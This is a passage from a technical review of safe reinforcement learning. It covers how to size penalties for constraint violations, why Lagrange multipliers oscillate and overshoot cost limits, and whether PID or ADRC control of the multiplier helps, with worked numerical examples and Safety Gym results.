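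Tessler and colleagues offer an explanation for such failures. An agent's return grows as it learns, so a penalty that is small relative to the final return can far outweigh the return early in training. The agent then learns only to avoid the penalty and settles into a poor policy that no small change would improve.

The robot with three driving policies shows how this can happen. At λ = 0.5, the steering policy scores 8, the timid policy 4 and the straight-line policy −4, so the penalty is well chosen. But suppose the robot has barely learned to drive and earns a return of 1 at a cost of 30. It scores −14, while standing still would score about 0. Almost any reduction in movement raises its score, and once it stops moving, it collects no experience of reaching the goal.

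This problem is well known among researchers who train legged robots. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the robot could learn to ignore its commands and stand still, because doing so kept several penalties low. The paper therefore multiplies the penalties by a factor that rises slowly from 0 to 1, so that the robot first learns to move at the commanded speed in any manner and then learns to move well. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) uses an earlier version of this schedule, in which the factor starts just low enough to prevent standing still and reaches about 0.9 or 1 by the end of training. *GeCCo* (2025) ties some penalties to the robot's progress instead of to time. They start at zero and grow with the difficulty level, which goes up when the robot completes at least ten stages in an episode and down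 when it completes fewer than five.

Training can also start without a penalty, as *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* does for its penalised quadrotor to avoid poor exploration early on.

*RLVP* (2026) tested the extreme case, a penalty with no reward for completing the task, and success fell to zero on every seed. This is expected, since doing nothing is then the best policy. An agent that has not yet discovered how to earn reward has much the same incentive to do nothing.

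Raising the penalty gradually helps the agent learn, but it means violations are penalized least early in training, when the agent is least skilled. This does no harm in a simulator, but on a real robot it aggravates Ray and colleagues' second objection, that a penalty can be right for the final policy and still allow unsafe policies during training. A large constant penalty may make early training safer, but partly because the robot hardly moves.

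### A penalty derived from the task

Some designers want no unsafe acts at all, and for them a large penalty is not obviously a mistake. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, argue that an ordinary reward is enough in this case. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty on unsafe states that makes every optimal policy as safe as possible, whatever the rewards of the task. A penalty above the following size is always sufficient:

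(R_max − R_min) × D / C.

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. D is the longest average time any policy can take to reach the end of an episode. C is the smallest nonzero difference that the choice of policy can make to the probability of ending safely.

An agent can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D by taking a risk, and any real risk raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least C, so the expected penalty outweighs the gain. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, episodes last up to 100 steps and C is 0.01, the bound is 10,000. Calculating the exact Minmax penalty is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known for the general case. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore estimate a sufficient penalty from the returns the agent learns to expect. In a grid world with lava, the agent learned a larger penalty when its moves were more likely to slip.

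In their main Safety Gym test, they used the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot and ended the episode as soon as the robot touched a hazard. They compared TRPO with the learned penalty against CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, both with a cost limit of 0. The two constrained methods learned risky policies that collected high returns in short episodes and often ended in collisions. With the learned penalty, the robot failed far less often but also collected lower returns.

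In the original task, where the episode continues after contact, the constrained methods had a limit of 25. The learned penalty still led to fewer unsafe steps, but the robot struggled to earn reward while avoiding the hazards. The theory does not cover this case because it assumes an unsafe state ends the episode. The first comparison may also put the Lagrangian method at a disadvantage. An episode that stops at the first contact has a cost of at most 1, so λ must be much higher to deter a collision than if each collision involved dozens of unsafe steps.

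ROSARL's penalty is designed to achieve the lowest possible risk, so it does not solve the problem of choosing λ for a limit of 25. The penalty would be too large for a designer who can accept some unsafe steps. Nangue Tasse and colleagues criticise constrained methods for usually tolerating limits as large as 25. Their method also treats all unsafe states as equally bad, though they suggest smaller weights for less serious ones.

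*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the method with a simpler rule. The penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest returns that the agent has estimated for any state, so the designer has nothing new to tune. The penalty should grow in proportion to the rewards if they are all scaled up. It should also start small, since an untrained agent expects roughly the same return everywhere, and grow as the agent learns. The rule could therefore reduce the problems of scale and of large early penalties, at least for designers who want as few unsafe acts as possible.

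### Penalties that can be too large without much harm

If the limit is above zero and the penalty applies only to the amount by which average cost exceeds it, a designer can calculate a sufficient coefficient in advance. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a paper on language model safety, proves that λ ≥ R_max/ε keeps the excess at or below ε, where R_max here is the highest possible return. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 30 and the designer will accept an average cost of 1 unit over the limit. With λ = 30, any policy that exceeds the limit by more than 1 unit scores below zero, which is worse than any policy that stays within the limit.

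In theory, this answers Ray and colleagues' first objection, but only if the algorithm finds the best policy. Belouadah and colleagues warn that large coefficients can make the updates noisier and the agent too cautious.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) penalise only the episodes that exceed the budget, so a larger penalty has no direct effect on the score of a policy that always stays within it. They add the cost so far to the agent's state so that the agent can take account of how much of the budget remains. Requiring every episode to stay within the budget is stricter than the usual requirement, because an episode under the budget cannot make up for one over it.

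*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) presents IP3O, a method that adds a small bonus for keeping cost under the limit. The bonus levels off as cost falls further, and above the limit it becomes a penalty proportional to the excess. As with P3O, the penalty coefficient, here η, must be at least λ*. A second setting, α, controls how large the bonus can become.

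If return rises by about λ* for each unit of cost near the limit, the best policy under this objective has a cost roughly α ln(η/λ*) below the limit. With α = 0.5, a coefficient η ten times too large would leave only 1.15 units of the allowed cost unused. On the velocity tasks, IP3O stayed within the limit of 25 and earned more than P3O, whose penalty starts abruptly at the limit. IP3O still needed tuning, since Hazra and colleagues used α = 0.5 for the velocity tasks and 0.1 for navigation.

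## Why does a Lagrange multiplier oscillate and overshoot the cost limit?

A Lagrangian method searches for λ during training, and the agent may break the limit in the meantime. After each batch of episodes, it applies the standard update, given earlier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excesses. It therefore depends on how far cost has been above or below the limit throughout training, and very little on the current cost.

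The algorithm cannot calculate the right λ from the current cost alone. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, λ should minimise λ(d − J_C), which is linear in λ. If the cost J_C is above the limit d, the best λ is the largest one allowed, and if the cost is below the limit, the best λ is zero. The measured cost therefore shows whether to raise or lower λ but not by how much, so the algorithm changes λ in small steps and checks how the policy responds.

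Suppose cost passes the limit while λ is near zero. The excess is small at first, so λ grows slowly and cost keeps rising. By the time λ is large enough to stop the rise, cost is well above the limit. The policy then becomes more cautious and cost falls, but λ keeps growing until cost is back at the limit. At that point λ is at its highest, so cost falls below the limit and the agent becomes more cautious than it needs to be. Once cost is below the limit, λ starts to fall, but cost keeps dropping until λ is low enough to let it rise again, and λ is still falling when cost next reaches the limit.

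### One cycle in numbers

In an invented example, reward learning pushes cost up by 2 units per iteration and the multiplier pushes it down by λ. The limit is 25, η is 0.05, and the run starts with a cost of 25 and λ = 0. If we treat iterations as continuous time t, the two rates of change are

dJ_C/dt = 2 − λ and dλ/dt = η(J_C − 25),

and the solution is

J_C = 25 + (2/√η) sin(√η t) and λ = 2 − 2 cos(√η t).

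| Iteration | Cost | λ | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | rising by 2 per iteration |
| 7 | 34 | 2 | at its peak |
| 14 | 25 | 4 | falling by 2 per iteration |
| 21 | 16 | 2 | at its lowest |
| 28 | 25 | 0 | rising by 2 per iteration |

Cost averages 25 but is above the limit half the time. A constant λ of 2 would hold cost steady. λ passes through 2 twice in every cycle, but cost is then farthest from the limit.

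With η = 0.2, the cost swings are half as large and half as long. Cost moves between about 20.5 and 29.5 and repeats every 14 iterations. The agent still spends half its time above the limit, but the total excess over a long run also halves. λ still swings between 0 and 4, but twice as fast.

Starting at the right λ would prevent the oscillation and overshoot, but only until the upward push on cost changed. If the agent discovered a faster route and the push grew from 2 to 3, cost would begin to swing by about 4.5 units either way. Stooke and colleagues note that this push does change as the agent learns, and that λ may drift from its ideal value even if it starts there.

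*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the instability to updates of λ inherently lagging behind rapid changes in the policy's safety. Late cost measurements add to the lag. If each update of λ in the example used the cost from one iteration earlier, cost would swing between about 10 and 36 instead of 16 and 34.

### The damped oscillator

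The example behaves like a weight on a spring with no friction. Excess cost, y = J_C − d, takes the place of the weight's distance from rest. Real tasks usually have some friction, because an agent that is allowed more cost takes the most rewarding risks first and gains less from each further one. Suppose the upward push weakens by k for every unit of cost above the limit. The excess then follows

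y″ + ky′ + ηy = 0,

where each prime is a rate of change per iteration. With η = 0.05 and k = 0.1, cost peaks at about 31.6 on the first swing and 26.6 on the second, and then settles at 25.

Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, derived the general form of this equation for neural networks, long before anyone used it for safe reinforcement learning. In a network with many weights, a matrix replaces k. This matrix is the second derivatives of the objective plus λ times those of the constraint, so it measures how sharply the two curve. Platt and Barr define an energy that combines the speed of the weights with the squared violation. If the matrix is positive definite, there is friction in every direction, so the energy falls to zero and the system settles where the constraint holds. This always happens when the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear.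 In their test with a linear objective, where the task was to recover a pattern from a noisy signal, the oscillations did not die down until they added a quadratic penalty on violations.

The friction is therefore weaker when the trade-off between return and cost is closer to a straight line. If the push on cost equals the slope of the trade-off curve minus λ, small swings around a cost of 25 die out five times as fast on the earlier curve 10√c as on 1.53c^0.9, which is nearly straight. A 10% error in a fixed penalty also did the most damage on the straighter curve. At least in this simple model, a task that makes a fixed penalty hard to tune also makes an adaptive multiplier slow to settle. When the policy is a neural network, friction isn't guaranteed in every direction.

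### Oscillation in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues saw cost oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly, in most of the Safety Gym environments where they used the standard update. In one of these, DoggoButton1 (the level 1 Button task with the four-legged robot), cost and return oscillated at all four limits they tried, from 50 to 200, with a multiplier step size of 0.01. At a limit of 200, λ lagged cost by a quarter of a cycle, as in the table above. This lag is typical of a badly tuned integral controller, meaning one whose correction depends only on accumulated error.

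On DoggoGoal2, with a cost limit of 50, increasing the multiplier's step size over several orders of magnitude made the oscillations smaller and shorter until they disappeared, probably because they had become smaller than the measurement noise. Return also fell. On DoggoButton1, a step size of 0.1 removed the oscillation visible at 0.001 but also gave a lower final return.

The lower return seems to come from λ reacting to noise. If a batch of episodes happens to cost 10 units more than the policy's true average, a step size of 0.001 adds 0.01 to λ, while a step size of 0.1 adds 1. Stooke and colleagues weight reward by 1/(1 + λ) and cost by λ/(1 + λ), so a rise in λ from 0 to 1 moves half of the total weight from reward to cost. With the large step size, the weight jumped between its extremes early in training, and the agent learned little about earning reward in the iterations when almost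 all of the weight was on cost.

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, found a similar trade-off with a very different algorithm, which trains teams of agents inside a learned simulator. On a simulated robot with a tight limit, the multiplier rose too slowly for the agents to meet the limit. With a step size ten times larger, they met it but earned a lower reward.

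### What the update guarantees about average cost

The standard update does keep average cost under control, as long as λ itself doesn't grow too much. Shmueli and Shperberg give the proof, which takes only a few lines. Let J_k be the cost measured at iteration k. Taking the maximum with zero can only raise λ, so

λ_{k+1} ≥ λ_k + η(J_k − d), and therefore J_k − d ≤ (λ_{k+1} − λ_k)/η.

Now add up these inequalities for K iterations. On the right, each λ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first and the last, so everything between them cancels. Dividing by K gives

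average excess cost ≤ (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK).

In the example, λ never exceeds 4, so with η = 0.05 the average cost is at most 25.8 over 100 iterations and 25.08 over 1,000. If λ stays bounded, the formula's upper bound on the average excess shrinks towards zero as training goes on.

A long Lagrangian run with a bounded λ will therefore end with a cost rate close to the target or below it, however much its cost swings. But this does not limit how many iterations exceed the target. With a limit of 25, an agent could have a cost of 26 in 24 iterations and a cost of 1 in the 25th. Its average cost would be 25, even though it broke the limit in 96% of iterations.

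In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call this problem error cancellation. Theorists usually measure learning by regret, the total shortfall over all episodes. Weak regret lets positive and negative violations cancel, so an algorithm that alternates between unsafe and overcautious policies can have zero weak regret while being unsafe in every second episode. Strong regret counts only the violations, much like the summed excess that Stooke and colleagues use. Müller and colleagues argue that driving too carefully in one episode does not make up for hitting a wall in the previous one. They also say that the cancellations come from real oscillations in the algorithms and are not just a weakness of the proofs.

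The bound is also of little use if λ keeps growing. Shmueli and Shperberg give a one-step example with a cost limit of 0. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. The agent learns from a model that predicts rewards correctly but was trained on data without the unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The agent prefers the unsafe action at every λ, because λ multiplies a predicted cost of 0. The algorithm measures the real cost, finds a violation and raises λ by η, and this repeats forever. After K iterations λ has grown by ηK, so the bound on the average excess cost is 1, which is exactly what the agent incurs.

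The example is extreme, but milder errors of this kind seem to be common in learned simulators. Shmueli and Shperberg compared predicted and real cost over 14-step stretches in 18 runs, and the model predicted too little cost in 17 of them. In the two settings they give figures for, it missed about a third of the real cost. An agent without a simulator still needs an estimate of which actions lead to cost, and λ can only amplify that estimate. λ also grows without end if no policy can meet the limit, which Platt and Barr describe for two contradictory constraints. A λ that climbs steadily through a run could therefore mean an impossible limit, a cost estimate that misses the hazard, or a step size that is too small.

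### Proofs that need a slow multiplier

Many convergence proofs avoid oscillation by making λ change much more slowly than the policy. Tessler and colleagues let both step sizes shrink during training and require the ratio of λ's step size to the policy's to approach zero. For example, the step sizes at iteration k could be 1/k for λ and 1/k^0.6 for the policy. Late in training, λ then hardly moves while the policy adapts to it. Each update of λ therefore responds to a policy that has almost settled, without the lag that causes oscillation.

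A slow multiplier also prolongs the initial violation. In the example with friction (k = 0.1), cost stops oscillating when η is 0.0025 or less. At η = 0.0025, cost rises to almost 40, then falls toward the limit without crossing it, so every iteration after the start is a violation. The summed excess is 800 units, compared with about 78 at η = 0.05, where cost oscillates.

By the same sum that gives the average-cost bound, if λ starts at 0 and settles at λ* without returning to zero on the way, the total cost in excess of the limit is exactly λ*/η, counting cost below the limit as negative. Dividing η by twenty therefore makes this total twenty times larger. A larger η is better for safety during training, although convergence theory favours a small one.

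Stooke and colleagues also criticize slow-multiplier proofs because they allow many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) adds that the Lagrangian method is safe once it has converged but doesn't guarantee safe policies during training, because λ may be too low at any moment. A proof of eventual convergence also doesn't establish how long convergence takes. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that convergence can be arbitrarily slow and that a run of any finite length can still oscillate and overshoot. It also considers methods that update the policy and λ at different speeds hard to tune.

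### The average policy and the last policy

Other proofs give a rate of convergence, but often only for an average over training. If the algorithm produces K policies, the guarantee applies to a mixture that picks one of them at random for each episode. In the frictionless example, a mixture over full cycles has an expected cost of 25, but a designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy could get any cost between 16 and 34.

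Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that any single policy drawn from the mixture may violate the limit badly. They show the difference between the mixture and a single policy on a problem with one state and two actions, where a standard method that updates the policy and λ together keeps oscillating.

A last-iterate guarantee applies to the final policy itself. Its return must be within ε of the best feasible return and its cost at most ε above the limit, and ε must shrink as training continues. Ding and colleagues proved the first such guarantee with a definite rate for methods that update the policy and λ at the same speed. One of their two methods adds a small bonus for random actions and makes λ decay slightly at every step:

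λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d)).

The bonus for randomness ensures that each λ has a single best policy, which removes the ties described earlier. The decay damps the swings, like friction. Adding it to the frictionless example with η = 0.05 and τ = 0.5 would halve the swings about every 55 iterations. However, cost would have to stay above the limit to offset the decay and hold λ at 2, so it would settle at 26 instead of 25. With τ = 0.05, cost would settle at 25.1, but the swings would take about 555 iterations to halve. A designer can correct for the excess by training with a slightly lower limit, and Ding and colleagues note that such a margin can eliminate violations from the final policy.

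The compromise between friction and accuracy helps explain why the proven rates are slow. Ding and colleagues assumed a known environment and a single constraint. Müller and colleagues extended the approach to several constraints and to environments that the agent has to explore. Their algorithm was the first of this type whose strong regret provably grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This guarantee covers training as a whole, so the final policy could still be one of the increasingly rare bad ones. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) put the number of episodes this approach needs for a final policy with error ε at about 1/ε¹⁴ and reduce it to about 1/ε⁶. Halving the permitted error then takes 64 times as many episodes instead of 16,384 times. Their results also cover some environments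 with too many states to list, provided a known set of features describes rewards and transitions well.

Lu and colleagues count policy updates instead of episodes, and their main results assume that the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly. The algorithm needs about 1/ε^3.5 policy updates if it alternates between updating the policy and λ, and about 1/ε² if it lets the policy nearly converge before each change in λ. Unlike most earlier proofs, theirs do not assume that an episode can start in any state.

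Tran and colleagues tested their method on a synthetic problem, where the version without the added friction swung more widely. Lu and colleagues used problems small enough for the algorithm to store a separate entry for every state, and they leave large control tasks to future work. None of these guarantees applies to a Safety Gym robot with an ordinary neural network policy and a cost estimate from thirty episodes.

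## Does PID control of the multiplier stop the oscillation?

PID control stops the oscillation in simple models. It also greatly reduced the oscillation in experiments by Stooke and colleagues, who were the first to apply it to a Lagrange multiplier, but later studies have found smaller and less consistent benefits. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms of a controller that engineers have long used to hold quantities such as temperature or speed at a set value. The standard multiplier update uses only the integral term, which responds to accumulated excess cost. PID control adds the other two terms, which respond faster.

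### The rule

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. It measures the average episodic cost J_C and subtracts the limit. The result is the present excess, Δ = J_C − d.
2. It adds Δ to a running total, I, and resets I to zero if the sum is negative.
3. It calculates how much cost has risen since the last measurement, R, and counts a fall as zero.
4. It sets λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D R).

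The designer chooses the three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. If K_P and K_D are both zero, the rule reduces to the ordinary Lagrangian method, with K_I as the step size η.

Suppose the limit is 25, cost has risen from 27 to 29, and the running total is now 40. With gains of K_P = 0.45, K_I = 0.05 and K_D = 0.5, the proportional, integral and derivative terms are 1.8, 2 and 1, so λ = 4.8. The ordinary method would give λ = 2. If cost then falls to 26, λ drops to 2.5, but under the ordinary method it would rise slightly, to 2.05.

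### What each term does

In the earlier example without friction, where reward learning pushed cost up by 2 units per iteration and η was 0.05, cost swung between 16 and 34 indefinitely. With a proportional term, the excess y = J_C − 25 follows

y″ + K_P y′ + ηy = 0.

K_P therefore acts as friction. The oscillation disappears once K_P reaches 2√η, which is about 0.45.

| Iteration | Cost, K_P = 0 | Cost, K_P = 0.45 | λ, K_P = 0.45 |
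|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 7 | 34 | 27.9 | 2.2 |
| 14 | 25 | 26.2 | 2.2 |
| 21 | 16 | 25.4 | 2.1 |
| 28 | 25 | 25.1 | 2.0 |

With the proportional term, cost peaks at about 28.3 in the fifth iteration and then falls towards the limit of 25. It never drops below the limit, so the agent is always slightly in violation, but the excess totals only 40 units over the whole run, compared with 80 units every 28 iterations without the proportional term.

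A larger K_P would not reduce the total excess of 40 units, which would still be λ*/η, here 2/0.05. At K_P = 2, cost would peak at only about 26, but the remaining excess would take about 27 iterations to halve. The integral term is still necessary because, with a proportional term alone, cost would have to stay 4.4 units above the limit to keep λ at 2.

The derivative term reacts to a rise in cost even when cost is below the limit, but on its own it does not damp the swings. With K_D = 0.5 and no proportional term, the example's first peak falls from 34 to about 32, but cost then keeps swinging between about 18 and 32. This agrees with Stooke and colleagues' general equations, in which the proportional term adds friction in the directions that change cost, while the derivative term acts more like added weight and weakens any existing friction.

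Both terms also make λ more sensitive to noise. If a batch's average cost happens to be 10 units above the policy's true average, the integral term adds 0.5 to λ, but a proportional gain of 0.45 adds another 4.5 for that iteration. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the proportional signal, giving each new measurement a weight of only 5%, and calculated the rise in cost over 15 iterations. Smoothing brings back some of the lag that causes oscillation. In the example, where a swing takes 28 iterations, the same smoothing would leave swings that take about 90 iterations to halve in size. It does much less harm when a swing takes hundreds of iterations.

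Gains can also be too high. Ji and colleagues warn that too large a K_P makes λ oscillate, and that too large a K_D makes it respond too strongly to noise. In the example, with one measurement per iteration and a K_P above about 2, an update that corrects an excess leaves cost further below the limit than it had been above it, so cost jumps back and forth across the limit.

### When the running total grows too large

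The integral term causes a separate problem when training starts far above the limit. Cost can exceed a limit of 25 by hundreds of units but can fall at most 25 units below it. Suppose an untrained agent averages a cost of 200 for ten iterations. The running total reaches 1,750, and the agent would need 70 iterations with no unsafe steps to bring it back to zero. If the limit is zero, the total can never fall. The agent may therefore stay overcautious long after it has learned to avoid hazards, and the proportional term does little to prevent this.

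*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the total grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. It replaces the total with a weighted average of past excesses that gives older measurements less and less weight. This prevents the build-up, but if cost stayed at the limit, the average would fall to zero, and so would λ. In the example, with K_P = 0.45 and K_I = 0.05, cost would settle at 29 instead of 25.

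### The 2020 experiments

Stooke and colleagues added the rule to PPO and ran their main comparison on four Safety Gym tasks:

| Robot and task | Cost limit |
|---|---|
| Point, level 1 Goal | 25 |
| Car, level 1 Button | 50 |
| Doggo, level 2 Goal | 50 |
| Doggo, level 1 Button | 200 |

On each task they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with K_P at 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs for each setting. The ordinary Lagrangian method is the case K_P = 0, so it had the same network and the same range of step sizes as the new method, which makes this comparison fairer to the baseline than most later ones.

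Proportional control reduced the summed excess on all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. Above 0.1, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. On Doggo's Goal task, a proportional term reduced most oscillations to the level of the measurement noise when K_I exceeded 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high as long as K_I was below 0.1. The usable range of K_I on that task therefore spanned about three orders of magnitude.

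In Stooke and colleagues' experiments on Doggo's Goal task, proportional control reached combinations of high final return and low summed excess that the ordinary method did not reach at any step size. On Doggo's Button task, with K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight on cost stayed fairly steady over 40 million steps. It did not jump as it had in the ordinary method with a large step size, so the agent could keep learning about reward. In another test on the Button task, K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits from 50 to 200.

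In a separate test on Doggo's Button task, the derivative term removed the overshoot both with and without proportional control, and it slowed the approach to the limit. When the limit was raised during training, from 10 to 35 for Point and from 50 to 100 for Car, the derivative term made cost rise more gradually towards the new limit and reduced the overshoot. A slower rise gives anyone supervising the training more time to intervene.

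These are good results for the method, but each setting had only four runs, and Stooke and colleagues chose the gains by hand. They also measured violations only during training. A steadier λ should make the final policy depend less on when training stops, but they did not test finished policies separately.

### Rescaling the gradients

Like a fixed penalty, a PID controller depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is ten times larger, all three gains have to be ten times larger too. Stooke and colleagues correct for this in the policy update. The algorithm computes one gradient for return and one for cost, which are the directions in which to change the network's weights to raise each of them fastest. It then combines them as

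(1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C, where u = λ/(1 + λ) and β = ‖∇J_R‖/‖∇J_C‖.

The factor β scales the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so λ = 1 always gives reward and cost equal influence. If the reward gradient has length 6 and the cost gradient has length 2, β is 3. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises β to 30, and the combined gradient keeps its direction. When the limit binds, λ should also settle at 1, because the two gradients cancel at the best policy. This makes 1 a natural starting value, although Stooke and colleagues kept starting λ at 0.

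They tested the correction with Point in the level 1 Goal task, multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without it, the three versions learned very differently: with rewards ten times larger, training behaved as if the gains had been ten times smaller, and λ hadn't reached its final value by the end of training. With the correction, cost and return followed nearly the same course in all three versions. It also worked without proportional control, both on this task and on Doggo's level 2 Goal task. An alternative that compared how far each gradient would change the agent's behaviour also worked, but less uniformly.

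Even with the correction, the controller measures excess in units of cost, so λ rises ten times as fast if costs and the limit are both ten times larger. The ratio β could also become very large and noisy when the agent rarely meets a hazard and the cost gradient is close to zero. Most of the paper's experiments, including the comparisons of gains, did not use the correction.

### Why later comparisons found less

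*Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and an ordinary Lagrangian version of TRPO, even after considerable tuning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* cites *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that PID often fails to outperform the ordinary update.

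Studies may disagree partly because they measure violations differently. Damping the oscillation mainly reduces the total cost above the limit, summed over training, and hardly changes the long-run average cost. A study that compares average cost could therefore find no difference even if PID control had eliminated the oscillation. *Saute RL* reports the mean and upper percentiles of episodic cost during training, which combine swings in the policy's average cost with ordinary variation between episodes.

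The gains are another possible cause, because the right K_P depends on how strongly the policy responds to λ. If one unit of λ lowers cost by b units per iteration, the oscillation in the example disappears at K_P = 2√(η/b), which is 1.4 for b = 0.1 and 0.14 for b = 10. At b = 10, a gain of 0.45 would make cost jump back and forth at every iteration. Nobody knows b in advance, and it can change during training.

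Differences in software make it harder to reuse one study's PID gains in another. Stooke and colleagues divided costs by ten, so their K_P of 1 has a different effect in a program that does not. The *Lagrange Multiplier* page in the documentation of OmniSafe, a widely used library, gives a formula that adds the three terms to the previous λ, whereas the original rule sets λ equal to their sum. Anyone who programmed the method from OmniSafe's formula would accumulate the proportional term as well, and lose its damping effect.

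The effect of PID control also seems to depend on the base algorithm. The best evidence comes from *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares a new controller with the ordinary and PID methods. The experiments covered two robots, Car and Racecar, on four tasks each, with four base algorithms and five seeds. With TRPO, PID had a lower average cost than the ordinary method on all eight combinations of robot and task. With PPO, it did so on six, although the differences were usually smaller than the variation between seeds. With DDPG and TD3, it did so on at most four.

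Unlike TRPO and PPO, DDPG and TD3 are off-policy algorithms, so they also learn from stored experience that older policies collected. Their estimate of which actions lead to cost may therefore be out of date or wrong, and a steadier λ cannot correct it. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it does not apply to *Saute RL*, which used TRPO. No study has varied the gains, the task and the base algorithm separately, so how much each contributes is still unknown.

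### ADRC: a moving target and an estimated disturbance

Zhang and colleagues designed their controller to depend less on hand-tuned gains. It uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from the 1990s, instead of PID.

The first is a moving target. It starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the limit, at a speed set by the parameter c_r. With c_r at 0.1, a limit of 25 and a starting cost of 65 that is not yet changing, the target is about 54 after ten time steps, 33 after thirty and 27 after fifty. The controller compares cost with this target, so the large initial excess over the limit does not make λ rise sharply. The method therefore allows some early violations to avoid bigger swings later.

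The second is an estimate of the "disturbance", meaning everything other than λ that pushes cost up or down, such as reward learning or a change in the policy. The controller computes this estimate from how cost has been changing and sets λ to cancel the disturbance. In the example, it would estimate the upward push of 2 directly, without waiting for excess cost to accumulate. A setting called ω_o, which the algorithm recalculates from recent costs during training, determines how fast the estimate adapts.

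Combining the two parts gives a PID rule for the distance from the moving target, with one small extra term for the target's curvature. Its gains depend on ω_o and two constants, k_ap and k_ad:

K_P = k_ap + ω_o k_ad, K_I = ω_o k_ap, K_D = k_ad + ω_o.

With the paper's usual constants (k_ap = 0.1 and k_ad = 0.01), an ω_o of 1 would give ADRC proportional, integral and derivative gains of 0.11, 0.1 and 1.01, compared with 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 for the PID baseline. ADRC may therefore owe some of its advantage to much larger integral and derivative gains, which a PID controller could also use. Zhang and colleagues describe PID as a special case of their method, but no positive values of k_ap, k_ad and ω_o reproduce the gains of their PID baseline.

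They tested ADRC on twelve combinations of robot and task, with a limit of 25 and four million steps per run. These are some of the results with PPO. The percentages are the share of single training episodes with a cost above 25, and the other figures are average episodic costs over training:

| Robot and task | Ordinary Lagrangian | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Button | 90%, 84 | 85%, 69 | 50%, 34 |
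| Car, Circle | 47%, 34 | 53%, 31 | 21%, 19 |
| Racecar, Goal | 81%, 54 | 72%, 49 | 47%, 30 |
| Racecar, Push | 58%, 36 | 71%, 50 | 47%, 29 |

ADRC did best on all four, but its average cost still exceeded the limit on three of them. With the Ant robot, all the methods kept average cost well below 25, so there was little to improve. ADRC's advantage was less consistent with the off-policy algorithms. With both DDPG and TD3, for example, it exceeded the limit more often than the ordinary method on Racecar's Button task.

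Some of the improvement comes from keeping the cost further below the limit. On the Hopper velocity task with TRPO, ADRC reduced the share of episodes above the limit from 39% to 1%, but its average cost was only 12 and its return during training was a quarter lower than PID's. On Swimmer, however, it had fewer violations and a higher return.

The paper reports a reduction in violations of up to 74%. This figure matches a test on Racecar's Goal task with PPO, where 79% of episodes exceeded the limit with PID and 20% with ADRC. The 20% came from the best of three values of k_ap, while PID used OmniSafe's default gains. Another table in the paper lists the same 20% under Car's Push task with TRPO and gives 24% for Racecar's Goal task with PPO, which would make the reduction 70%. In the five-seed comparison on Racecar's Goal task, the reduction was 35%.

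ADRC needs tuning as well. On Car's Push task with PPO, ADRC with k_ap = 1 exceeded the limit in 86% of episodes, compared with 67% for PID and 46% for the ordinary method. On Racecar's Goal task, raising c_r from 0.05 to 0.25 increased the share of episodes above the limit from 34% to 63%.

Zhang and colleagues also varied PID's derivative gain to show that PID is sensitive to tuning. On Car's Push task, lowering K_D from 0.01 to 0.001 raised average cost from 35 to 121. But both gains are so small that the derivative term hardly affects λ. A 10-unit rise in cost adds 0.1 to λ at the higher gain and 0.01 at the lower one. The jump in cost is therefore more likely due to a failed run than to the change in gain. They did not tune all three PID gains for each task, so their experiments do not show that ADRC beats a well-tuned PID controller. No independent group appears to have replicated the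 results.

### Augmented Lagrangians

A designer can also damp the swings by changing the training objective. An augmented Lagrangian subtracts a quadratic penalty as well as the usual multiplier term:

J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (ρ/2)(J_C − d)².

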